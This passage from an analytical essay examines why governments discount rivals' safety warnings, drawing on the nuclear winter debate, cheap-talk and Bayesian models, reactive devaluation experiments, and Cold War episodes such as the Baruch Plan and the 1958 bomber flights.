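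Each step involved guesswork. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no oceans to store heat and no winds to spread the smoke unevenly. TTAPS acknowledged that the oceans would soften the cooling. Weinberger also cited a study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found that fires there would make 30 to almost 300 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, depending on the month. This finding affected only part of the total, since burning cities were a separate source of smoke.

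The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the work in December 1984. Its committee found a "clear possibility" that a major nuclear war would severely affect great portions of the northern temperate zone, but said that not enough was known to make exact predictions. A Pentagon science panel considered the evidence as consistent with no long-term effect as with months of subfreezing temperatures.

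### What American intelligence made of the Soviet campaign

Soviet scientists took up the hypothesis in 1983 and publicly described its effects as certain, which led American officials to ask whether Moscow believed it. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department's intelligence staff answered in a secret CIA assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). The analysts relied mainly on scientific and diplomatic contacts, but also used foreign media and the debriefing of a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. They declined to judge whether the hypothesis was true.

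The analysts judged the Soviet research harshly. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician who had learned climate modelling in the United States, led the work using a simplified American model. He and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov used the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, compared with the 100 to 300 million estimated in TTAPS. They also assumed that smoke and dust together would absorb all the sunlight, when 50 to 70 percent would have been more reasonable. They found that the United States would cool by about 40°C, while Western models that included the oceans gave about 10°C. The analysts credited the Soviet group with two modest advances, being the first to use a three-dimensional model and adding moving smoke, but noted that Western scientists would dispute their low opinion of the rest.

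The analysts mainly found a wide gap between what Soviet officials said publicly about nuclear winter and what they believed privately. In public, Aleksandrov said that a nuclear war of any size would wipe out the human race or reduce it to a state lower than prehistoric. In private, Soviet scientists admitted their errors and said substantial uncertainties remained. Kirill Kondratyev, a Soviet specialist on atmospheric particles, suggested that Aleksandrov and others had gone far beyond what their limited work justified.

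This evidence shows that scientists overstated their results, but it is much weaker evidence of what the leaders thought. The analysts admitted that they did not know the leaders' private views, and they had no report of what any leader had concluded. Yevgeniy Velikhov, the influential physicist behind the Soviet programme, had said that he briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. The analysts reasonably inferred from this that the leaders probably expected some cold and darkness in some regions, but not the end of life on earth.

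The analysts had better evidence of an organised campaign. Foreign scientists sometimes arrived at conferences to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report, including a statement on nuclear winter. Between August and October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreign audiences mentioned the subject about once a week. Aleksandrov testified before the US Congress. The analysts believed the campaign was meant to use scientists' credibility to persuade Western publics, and eventually their leaders, that the American arsenal was too large. Meanwhile, Moscow opposed deep cuts in its own strategic forces, a contradiction Soviet media did not discuss.

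The analysts also considered what would show that Soviet leaders had come to believe their own warning. One sign would be larger food reserves. Civil defence planned for about 30 days of survival after an attack, and fear of nuclear winter could extend that to about a year. Another sign would be a bigger role in the research for the state weather service, whose scientists knew much more about climate than Aleksandrov's group of computer specialists. The military would also have reason to ask whether prevailing winds might leave the Soviet Union colder than the United States, and to do its own classified research. The analysts had found no such research and no significant military interest, although they thought weapons officials were at least following the civilian studies.

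Soviet officials had a strong reason to doubt the hypothesis, because their war plans called for massive early strikes, which would have been suicidal if the hypothesis was right. The analysts expected Moscow to demand exceptionally high standards of proof, which the research probably could not meet. The Soviet government might therefore tell foreigners that the science was settled while treating it as hopelessly uncertain in its own military planning.

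The analysts expected no change in Soviet weapons because the science of nuclear winter was not yet convincing and, "more important", because Soviet leaders saw no apparent response to it in American weapons programmes. If Washington knew the most about nuclear winter and was still modernising its missiles, Moscow could easily conclude that Washington did not take the danger seriously.

### The American response

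Washington interpreted Soviet behaviour in much the same way. Weinberger, reporting to Congress in March 1985, found no evidence that Moscow regarded the subject "as anything more than an opportunity for propaganda". He also thought it misleading to suggest that the United States could cut its arsenal dramatically without any sign of similar Soviet steps. Even if both governments had privately thought the danger fairly likely, each could still have taken the other's inaction as a reason for its own.

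Weinberger took the science seriously enough to support more research, and the Defense Department's spending on it rose from $400,000 in fiscal 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. But he concluded that the possibility of severe climatic effects strengthened the case for existing policy. He argued that more accurate weapons with lower yields would start fewer fires, and that missile defences might reduce the climatic damage more than any arms cuts Moscow was likely to accept. Each argument, though not absurd, supported something the Reagan administration already wanted.

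By 1985 the two governments had exchanged positions on missile defence. In 1967 Kosygin had said that perfected defences would neutralise nuclear war, and McNamara had warned that they would drive the arms race. In 1985 the American defence secretary promised that defences could help lead to a world without nuclear arms, while Soviet spokesmen toured conferences saying that no effective defence existed. As in the 1960s, each side's beliefs had come to suit its programmes, but the programmes had reversed.

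Other parts of the American government treated the reality of the danger and the Soviet use of it as separate questions. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons, sponsored the National Academy's review. According to the National Security Archive, the agency described the cooling from smoke as "atmospheric trauma" in a chart for a February 1984 briefing. The agency also paid for two studies by the Soviet specialist Leon Gouré, in 1985 and 1986, of what he called Soviet exploitation of the hypothesis. President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", and in 1988, after several years of well-documented Soviet propaganda, an interagency study still projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution.

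They were right not to. Suppose Moscow was 90 percent likely to publicise nuclear winter whether or not it was real, since the story was useful either way. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 30 percent chance before the campaign should still give it 30 percent afterwards. Western officials had good reason to disregard the Soviet claim of independent confirmation, because the Soviet results came from American models and data with exaggerated inputs. But Moscow's quoting the American research was no reason to think less of it. The assessment had identified a ploy, but officials needed scientific evidence to judge whether the hypothesis itself was true.

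### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had created the nuclear winter story to stop the United States from deploying missiles in Western Europe. Pete Earley published the claim in *Comrade J* (2008), and people still repeat it as a reason to dismiss the hypothesis.

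The order of events rules out the strong version of this claim. A Swedish journal commissioned Crutzen's article in 1981. The American team began applying its work on dust to nuclear war that same year and held a scientific review in Boston in April 1983. The Soviet group presented its first report that August, and the CIA's analysts thought it had probably got its basic inputs at the Boston review. They remarked that this was unusually fast for Soviet science. It was possible mainly because Aleksandrov had already brought back versions of an American climate model. The analysts had access to secret sources and good reason to expose a Soviet fabrication, yet they concluded that the Soviet research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models.

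Soviet agencies could still have promoted the nuclear winter hypothesis covertly, and given the open campaign, it would be surprising if none had tried. But Soviet interest in the hypothesis may have been partly sincere. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act against nuclear weapons. A retired statesman's account of his own motives is not strong evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that Moscow treated the subject only as propaganda.

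### Where the science stands now

Better climate models have made the last step of the TTAPS calculation more secure. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, Aleksandrov's former co-author, simulated a war that put 150 million tons of smoke into the upper atmosphere. They found average global cooling of 7 to 8°C that lasted for years, longer than TTAPS had suggested. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models and estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger.

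The first two steps are still in dispute. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos group had modelled an area with unusually little to burn. No one has measured the smoke from a modern city burning after a nuclear attack, so researchers estimate it from forest fires, the city fires of the Second World War and computer simulations. CIA analysts identified the same problem in 1984, when they wrote that confidence in the hypothesis would probably have to wait for measurements from large fires.

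## Why a rival's warning is discounted

The CIA's analysts gave little weight to Soviet claims about nuclear winter, and they did not have to be prejudiced against Moscow to do so. Prejudice can make a government discount a rival's warning too much, but even officials who reasoned perfectly would discount it substantially.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Even a warning that is only cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides want roughly the same thing. In Crawford and Sobel's model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ at all, the sender can't credibly report exactly what it knows. In effect, it reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges get fewer and broader as the two sides' interests diverge.

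Their standard example fits a warning about a danger well. Suppose the danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and only the speaker knows the level. The listener wants its restraint to equal the danger, so at a danger of 0.2 it wants restraint of 0.2. The speaker wants the listener to show a little more restraint than that, and the extra amount is the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the restraint it wanted and the restraint the listener chose.

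Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the listener believed exact figures, a speaker that knew the danger was 0.2 would report 0.3 to get the restraint it wanted. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the speaker would add more, and soon the listener would learn nothing from the figures.

The listener can still believe a less precise message. Suppose the speaker can say only "low" or "high", which both sides understand to mean below or above 0.3. The listener responds with restraint at the middle of the stated range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true danger is 0.2, the speaker wants restraint of 0.3. Saying "low" gets it 0.15 too little and saying "high" gets it 0.35 too much, so it tells the truth. Exaggerating no longer helps the speaker because it can't exaggerate by only a small amount.

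The dividing line between "low" and "high" is at ½ − 2b, where b is the bias. As the bias grows, the line moves down until almost every danger counts as "high". At a bias of ¼ the line reaches zero, so every danger counts as "high" and the word is uninformative.

| Bias | Ranges the speaker can credibly tell apart |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
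| 0.2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | None |

The top range is always the widest. A rival that wants more restraint than the listener does can be fairly precise about small dangers, but its alarms are too vague for the listener to tell a serious danger from an extreme one. The ¼ figure depends on this example's assumptions about the danger and the losses.

Losing the ability to communicate hurts the speaker too. With a bias of ¼ or more, the listener ignores every message and holds back by 0.5, the average, which is too little when the danger is greatest and the speaker most wants to be believed. With a bias of 0.1, even a crude message of "low" or "high" removes nearly two-thirds of the listener's average loss.

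The two sides may not manage even that. However large or small the bias, the model also has an outcome in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker, knowing this, says whatever it likes. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Two governments could therefore keep ignoring each other even when their interests are close enough for a useful exchange.

Much of the bias between rivals comes from relative position, because the speaker gains if the listener holds back and falls behind. The bias shrinks if the disaster would far outweigh anything either side could gain from a lead, but the listener often doubts that the disaster would be that bad.

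### The same warning at three levels of trust

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the speaker's bias. But governments usually have to guess whether a rival is sincere, and how much they believe its warning depends on that guess.

Suppose a listener puts the chance that a danger is real at 20 percent. A sincere rival studies the matter and sometimes gets it wrong. It warns 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. A rival seeking an advantage always warns. By Bayes's rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, the listener's belief after a warning should be

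0.2 × w₁ / (0.2 × w₁ + 0.8 × w₀)

Here w₁ is the chance of hearing a warning if the danger is real, and w₀ is the chance of hearing one if it isn't. If the rival is certainly sincere, these are 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability that the danger is real after a warning is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent. If the rival is as likely to be seeking an advantage as to be sincere, a warning is likely whether or not the danger is real, so hearing one raises the probability much less.

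| Chance that the rival is sincere | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief in the danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 30% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 21% |

If a listener put the danger at 20 percent before the warning, distrust of the rival is a reason to raise that estimate less, or not at all. Lowering it to 10 percent would be a mistake unless the rival is more likely to warn of a danger when it is false than when it is real.

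The discount can decide whether two states reach an agreement. In the earlier example of a joint pause, restraint was worthwhile only to a state that put the chance of disaster above 4 percent. Suppose a state starts with an estimate of 2 percent, and that if the danger is real, disaster is certain without restraint. A warning from a rival it trusted would raise its estimate to 16 percent, and it would accept the pause. If it thought the rival was as likely to be insincere as sincere, the same warning would raise its estimate to only 3.4 percent, and it would refuse.

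In this example, the listener would learn more from silence than from a warning. A rival seeking an advantage always warns, so silence would prove the rival sincere and lower the listener's estimate of the danger from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

### What the warning does to trust

A warning also changes what the listener thinks of the rival. If the chance of danger is 20 percent, a sincere rival would warn only 26 percent of the time, because it would usually find nothing to warn about. A rival seeking an advantage would warn every time. So a listener who initially thought the two kinds of rival equally likely should, after a warning, put the chance of a ploy at 79 percent.

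That figure depends on how likely the government thought the danger was beforehand, and a warning looks more like a ploy when the danger seemed less likely. If the government had put the danger at only 2 percent, a sincere rival would have warned less than 12 percent of the time, and the suspicion of a ploy rises to 90 percent.

The suspicion carries over to other dangers, so a disagreement about one danger reduces what the two governments can tell each other about the next. The same rival might later warn of an unrelated danger, which the listener again puts at 20 percent. If the listener were still at even odds about the rival, the new warning would raise its estimate to 30 percent. With suspicion at 79 percent after the first warning, the estimate rises only to 23 percent. If the listener had thought the first danger very unlikely, so that suspicion reached 90 percent, the estimate would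 rise only to 21 percent.

Repeating the warning also does little to persuade the listener. If the rival examines fresh evidence about the original danger and warns a second and then a third time, the listener's belief in the danger goes from 30 percent to 31 and back to 30, while its suspicion of a ploy rises from 79 percent to 85 and then 87. Suspicion rises because a sincere rival would sometimes find the new evidence reassuring and say so, while a rival seeking an advantage would warn every time.

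If the danger later proves real, suspicion of the rival falls from 79 percent to 53 percent, still slightly above where it began. A rival seeking an advantage would have given the same warning, so the warning's accuracy can't show that the rival was sincere. If the danger proves unreal, the suspicion rises to 91 percent.

These results assume that a scheming rival always warns, which is reasonable when warning has no downside for it. If warning harmed such a rival enough that it warned only one time in ten, the same warning would raise belief in the danger from 20 to 56 percent and lower suspicion of a ploy from 50 to 28 percent. This is why costly signals persuade people when words alone don't.

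### Why leaders and laggards both look suspect

Listeners often first guess whether a rival is sincere by asking who would gain. In a race, the leading state and the trailing state can both gain from restraint, but from different kinds of restraint.

If a leader is 12 months ahead of a rival that gains 6 months on it every year, its lead will shrink to 6 months after a year. If both stop all work for that year, the lead stays at 12 months. So when the leader calls for a freeze, the rival suspects it of trying to protect that lead.

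Now suppose the two states agree instead not to build anything more advanced than the best existing system. The leader must stop at once, but the laggard can continue until it reaches the same level. At its present speed, that would take 8 months, compared with two years if the leader kept advancing. So when the laggard calls for such a limit, the leader suspects it wants time to catch up.

Soviet officials would have had grounds for the first suspicion in the 1980s. Arms controllers had long used "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations kept the phrase but changed its meaning, so that arms control would shift the nuclear balance in America's favour. The American approach limited Soviet advantages in numbers but not American advantages in high technology,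 particularly in weapons for destroying the other side's forces. If that account is right, American officials were using the language of safety to seek an advantage, though the danger of a first strike could still have been real.

American officials could make the opposite complaint. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986), the Soviet Union proposed in October 1985 to cut strategic nuclear forces by half if the United States halted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence research programme. To a suspicious American, this looked like an attempt to stop a technological race that the Soviet Union expected to lose. Soviet officials might equally have feared that the programme would start a new arms race, as McNamara had once warned Kosygin such systems would.

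This kind of suspicion can arise without a particular safety appeal. In a study of how governments judge each other's intentions, Yarhi-Milo quotes a description of Beijing as seeing recent American policies in general as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". She argues that observers' assessments of a threat depend on which indicators they choose. An observer who judges a rival mainly by relative position will find a self-serving motive behind almost any appeal the rival makes.

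Learning that a rival would benefit from the restraint it proposes should change a listener's mind less than it usually does. Even sincere governments seldom propose restraint that would leave them worse off. If 90 percent of a sincere rival's proposals suit it and all of a scheming rival's do, then learning that a proposal suits the rival should raise the suspicion of a ploy from 50 percent to only 53 percent. The form of restraint can be better evidence of the rival's sincerity. A leader that asks for a ceiling, which would let others catch up, or a laggard that asks for a freeze, which would keep it behind, has chosen the form that helps it less.

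A laggard may also reject a proposal that it believes and would benefit from. In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) draw on their work with Israelis and Palestinians and in Northern Ireland. They think the weaker party in a conflict is especially unwilling to accept an agreement that prolongs a position it finds humiliating, even when the terms would improve on what it has. This is a lesson from practice, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a laggard could refuse even after a leader had proved that the danger was real and that the leader's motives were honest.

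### Reactive devaluation

Psychologists have tested whether people judge a proposal differently depending on who made it. Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described the effect in 1988. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) covers it in a chapter of a book about why disputes continue even when both sides would like to settle them.

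In the best-known experiment, Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a proposal for a drastic reduction in American and Soviet nuclear arms. The researchers attributed the same proposal to President Reagan for some people, to a group of unnamed policy analysts for others, and to Mikhail Gorbachev for others.

| Supposed author | Share who thought the proposal favoured the United States or was even-handed |
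|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Compared with the rough baseline from the analysts, Reagan's name added 10 percentage points and Gorbachev's subtracted 36, so most of the difference came from distrust of the adversary rather than loyalty to the president.

Gorbachev had in fact announced a sweeping plan for nuclear disarmament in January 1986, starting with a halving of strategic weapons. Its history shows how hard the pedestrians' task was. Two officials, Akhromeyev and Kornienko, had drafted the plan. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev saw it as a bold way to restart the stalled talks with Washington. Andrei Grachev, who later became his spokesman, believed that Gorbachev "trapped" his own military into supporting very deep cuts by adopting it. People inside one government can back the same appeal for different reasons, so the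 question of whether "Moscow" was sincere may have no single answer.

In another experiment, at Stanford University, students wanted the university to sell its South African investments because of apartheid. They rated possible plans, including the one the university eventually chose, more highly when the plans were hypothetical than when the university had announced them. They reacted this way even though the university was not their enemy. They may have reasoned that any concession the administration was willing to make must be the smaller one, or they may simply have wanted whatever they hadn't been offered.

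In the first of three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that the Israeli side had written. Those who believed it was Palestinian rated the same plan lower than those who knew it came from their own government.

The second study used a Palestinian plan and included Israeli Arabs as well as Israeli Jews. Both groups rated the plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Maoz and colleagues also asked about a proposal they attributed to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time. Jewish hawks and Arab respondents, but not Jewish doves, thought it was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. So reactive devaluation can also come from a government's own citizens, and a leader who accepts a rival's safety appeal may have to defend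 it against opponents at home who distrust both the leader and the rival.

The third study looked at whether people read the terms differently depending on who they thought had written them, which would explain some of the effect. A phrase such as "adequate security arrangements" could mean a few observers or a permanent garrison, and a reader will interpret it according to what they think the author wants. The same thing can happen with a safety appeal. Unless a rival's call to "slow down" specifies who would slow down, by how much and who would check, the listener has to guess, and a suspicious listener will guess answers that reflect badly on the speaker.

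*The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes a related experiment in which Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession. The offer always came from Israel, but some participants read that the Palestinians had accepted it and others that the Palestinians had rejected it. This difference changed how they rated the offer. If a rival's acceptance can make a proposal look worse, a government that wins its rival's agreement may find it harder to gain support for the proposal at home.

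### Double standards and the image of bad faith

A listener also judges a rival's warning by what the rival does, and people judge a rival's actions more harshly than their own side's. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp found in the early 1960s that American university students applied a double standard to similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union.

In *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, Oskamp and Hartry (1968) asked 320 first-year students about 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items people tend to rate alike. Warlike or hostile actions formed the main group for both countries. But the three smaller groups had little in common between the two, so the students seem to have sorted many of the remaining actions differently depending on which country had taken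 them. An observer who does this may see an action as a test of good faith when a rival takes it and as routine when their own government does.

*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated the study with American and French-Canadian students, using Oskamp's original statements that still applied and some newer ones. Both groups showed the double standard, and it was stronger among the Americans. Since the Canadians were not judging their own country, national pride can't be the whole explanation. Gender, education and party made little difference.

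These results come mostly from Americans judging the Soviet Union and from Israelis and Palestinians judging each other. Americans today trade and study with China far more than they ever did with the Soviet Union, so a Chinese leader's name may not lower support for a proposal by 36 points, and an American name may not do so in China. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

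*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) examines John Foster Dulles, who was secretary of state under President Eisenhower from 1953 to 1959. Holsti assumes that officials act on their image of a situation, whether or not it is accurate. He analysed Dulles's public statements and found that when Dulles saw the Soviet Union as less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to Soviet weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the country hardly changed. Political scientists came to call this an "inherent bad faith" image. It leads an observer to explain a rival's hostile acts by its character and its friendly acts by its circumstances.

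In terms of the Bayesian example, someone with this image thinks a hostile rival would make friendly gestures about as often as a well-meaning one, so a friendly gesture doesn't change their opinion of the rival. If hostile acts still count against the rival, that opinion can only get worse.

*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a similar pattern in Dulles's statements on brinkmanship, Soviet disarmament efforts and the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death. An argument is self-sealing if its advocate can reinterpret any objection as support. Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control. He could then treat a Soviet concession as evidence that American firmness was working and a refusal as evidence that more firmness was necessary.

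However, Ullrich finds in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Dulles and Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, after three years of change there. An image like Dulles's may therefore delay a change of view rather than prevent it, but even a delay can make an appeal fail when the shared danger is urgent.

### Bias or reasonable inference?

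*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) warns against treating such suspicion as evidence that people are irrational about their enemies. The psychologist Charles Osgood had complained that Westerners distrusted any man or proposal that the Soviets praised. Jervis answered that if someone believes the Russians are aggressive, it is logical for them to be suspicious of Russian moves. Any fault would lie in the belief about the Russians, not in the reasoning that leads from it to suspicion.

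Jervis adds that evidence about another state's intentions nearly always supports several readings. He compares it to looking at a ball with one eye, when a nearby golf ball and a distant basketball make the same pattern on the retina. Nobody would call it a distortion to pick the wrong one. Being right also doesn't show that someone had an open mind. Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous report about Nazi Germany into his existing beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's happened to be correct.

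Jervis thought that officials more often err by clinging to their views than by giving them up too easily. He cited an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards printed in the wrong colour for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Officials who believe a rival is dishonest may similarly be slow to recognise an honest warning from it, or may mistake the warning for a deception.

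The arms-cut experiment can't show how much of the drop from 80 to 44 percent was bias, because Gorbachev's name was real evidence. A Soviet leader was unlikely to propose something bad for the Soviet Union, and he knew more about Soviet forces than a passer-by did. The percentages can be read loosely as one person's confidence that the proposal wouldn't harm the United States. To go from 80 to 44 percent by sound reasoning, that person would have to think Gorbachev was about five times as likely to offer a harmful proposal as a harmless one, as many Americans in 1986 may have thought.

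The weak point in that inference is the step from "good for them" to "bad for us". The step makes sense when two states are dividing up territory, but much less when they share a danger, because a proposal that lowers the chance of disaster can be good for both. A listener who reasons this way about a safety appeal has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that only relative position is at stake.

An experiment could separate inference from bias by first asking people what they believe about the rival. Before naming any author, the researchers would ask how often the rival would offer a harmful proposal and how often a harmless one, then calculate how far each person's rating should fall. If the average respondent thought Gorbachev twice as likely to offer a harmful proposal as a harmless one, sound reasoning would lower their rating from 80 percent to 67, and the further 23-point drop to 44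 would need another explanation. But people's stated beliefs about a rival may themselves come from prejudice, and this method would treat those beliefs as reasonable.

Researchers could also ensure that the announcer's name reveals nothing about whose interests a plan serves. They could tell everyone that neutral experts had written the plan, that both governments had already approved it, and that a coin toss had decided which of them would announce it. If people still rated the plan lower when the rival announced it, that would be bias, provided they believed the coin toss story. The plan's terms would also have to be exact, so that nobody could read a different meaning into them.

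Jervis points out that states are not individuals and that findings from psychology should be applied to organisations with caution. A ministry can assign people to argue the other side, and it has sources that a pedestrian lacks. It also has budgets and careers that depend on a particular view of the rival.

Bland and Ross describe how people tend to treat their own view of a conflict as fact and attribute the other side's view to self-interest or ideology. They often enter talks expecting the other side to become reasonable once it has heard the facts, and they come away disillusioned when it doesn't. A listener with this habit will attribute even an honest warning to self-interest, and would find it hard to notice the mistake.

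Researchers studying safety appeals in an experiment would also need to ask people separately how large they think the danger is and whom they think the proposed restraint would favour. Someone who rates an arms cut lower because Gorbachev proposed it may be just as afraid of nuclear war as before, and researchers could not tell that from a single rating of the proposal.

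## Cold War safety appeals that were taken for manoeuvres

Governments that received safety appeals during the Cold War couldn't read the other side's internal memos about them. For several of these appeals, historians now can, and they can compare what the receiving government suspected with what the other side's officials were telling each other.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented President Truman at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, warned that an atomic arms race would endanger every country. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic operations, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb fuel. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

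A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, came up with the idea of international management. Its advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They reasoned that most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps in making a bomb, so inspectors watching national plants could easily miss material being diverted to weapons. If an international body ran the plants, a government that wanted a bomb would have to seize one, and everyone would notice. Baruch added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

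Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, and the order of the steps gave Soviet leaders reason to think so. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to a survey early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. If the plan had collapsed halfway, Washington would have had both the bombs and a good idea of where Soviet uranium lay. Even if it had succeeded, American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would also have depended on the goodwill of a Western majority.

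Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange controls. That would have disarmed the only nuclear power with no way to check whether others were secretly building bombs. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

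Truman's letters partly support the Soviet suspicion. He told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. American forces exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll that month, during the talks. But Acheson feared that the clause on vetoes would make the plan fail, which suggests he wanted it to succeed. Truman clearly meant to keep the monopoly during the transition, but that doesn't show he meant to keep it permanently.

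A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet physicists started up their first reactor a few days before the commission voted.

### The bomber flights of 1958

On 18 April 1958 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, protested that American aircraft carrying nuclear bombs were flying towards the Soviet frontier, and the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to stop the flights. Soviet officials warned that a confused pilot, a misread radar screen or a general's mistake could start a world war.

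The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in keeping the bombers on the ground, since they carried much of America's nuclear force. It could also hope to frighten the countries that let them fly overhead. *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a confidential report by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign radio for the CIA, found that Soviet broadcasters had hardly mentioned accidental war until November 1957. That month Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, responded to an American general's statement that armed bombers were constantly in the air. The broadcasters concentrated at first on flights over Europe, apparently to exploit neutralist feeling there.

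The monitors counted 119 commentaries in the 21 weeks before mid-April, or about six a week. They counted 95 in the week of Gromyko's protest, 154 in the next week, and 27 in the two weeks after the Council debate ended in early May. Soviet listeners heard only 3 of the first 119, and 15 of the 249 from the week of the protest and the week after.

Broadcasting mainly to foreigners isn't strong evidence of insincerity, because a government that truly feared an accident might not want to alarm its own people. The sudden drop is stronger evidence, because the Council had not stopped the flights and so the danger Moscow had described was as great as before.

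Part of the Soviet warning was wrong. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described a procedure called "Fail Safe", under which American bombers took off towards their targets when radar picked up something nobody could identify. At a set point on the route, each crew turned back unless it had received an order to go on. Gromyko stressed that American generals might fail to recall the bombers in time, but the crews did not need a recall order to turn back. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, noted in the *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* that the concept had been public since November 1957.

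Fail Safe did much less to prevent a mistake by the Soviet Union. A Soviet radar operator who saw bombers approaching could not know that they would turn round. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in March 1958, reports that the Air Force's chief of staff had ordered the alert force to launch automatically in a defence emergency. He expected future radars to pick up false targets, but claimed that launching the bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". He considered whether American crews might attack by mistake, but not how the launch might look to the Soviet Union.

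President Eisenhower had thought about how American aircraft might look from Moscow, though in a different setting. On 5 March the Soviet Union complained that an American military jet had crossed its Pacific coast three days earlier. Papers on The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, link the protest to a U-2 spy plane flying from Japan. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the incident, Eisenhower told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on 7 March that such operations could start a nuclear war by miscalculation. His advisers had urged him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be heading for the United States, and he supposed the Soviets might react the same way to an overflight.

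A spy plane on an overflight enters the rival's airspace, usually alone and without bombs, whereas the alert bombers were meant to turn back before reaching Soviet territory. So Eisenhower's concern about overflights wasn't a private endorsement of Gromyko's complaint about the bombers. But he reasoned that a frightened government might mistake an approaching aircraft for an attack, and that applies to a group of bombers at least as well as to one spy plane.

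The bombs themselves also carried some risk. A 1959 study at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault*. Sandia's engineers accepted that keeping the weapons ready for use meant giving up some safety.

### The Arctic counter-proposal

The United States answered the complaint by asking the Security Council to support an international inspection zone in the Arctic, where each side could watch for preparations for a surprise attack. On 2 May, ten members voted for the proposal and the Soviet Union vetoed it, its eighty-third veto (UN Security Council, *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting*, 1958). The Soviet draft called on the United States to stop the flights and urged an early summit. Only the Soviet Union voted for it, while nine members opposed it and Sweden abstained.

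Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative, called the veto "crowning proof" that Moscow didn't believe its own argument, because inspection would have dealt with the very danger Moscow had raised. He thought the complaint was intended to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks". Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative, replied that the American draft served only as propaganda. The French delegate asked why Moscow wanted to leave the question of surprise attack to a summit with no date if the danger was as urgent as it claimed.

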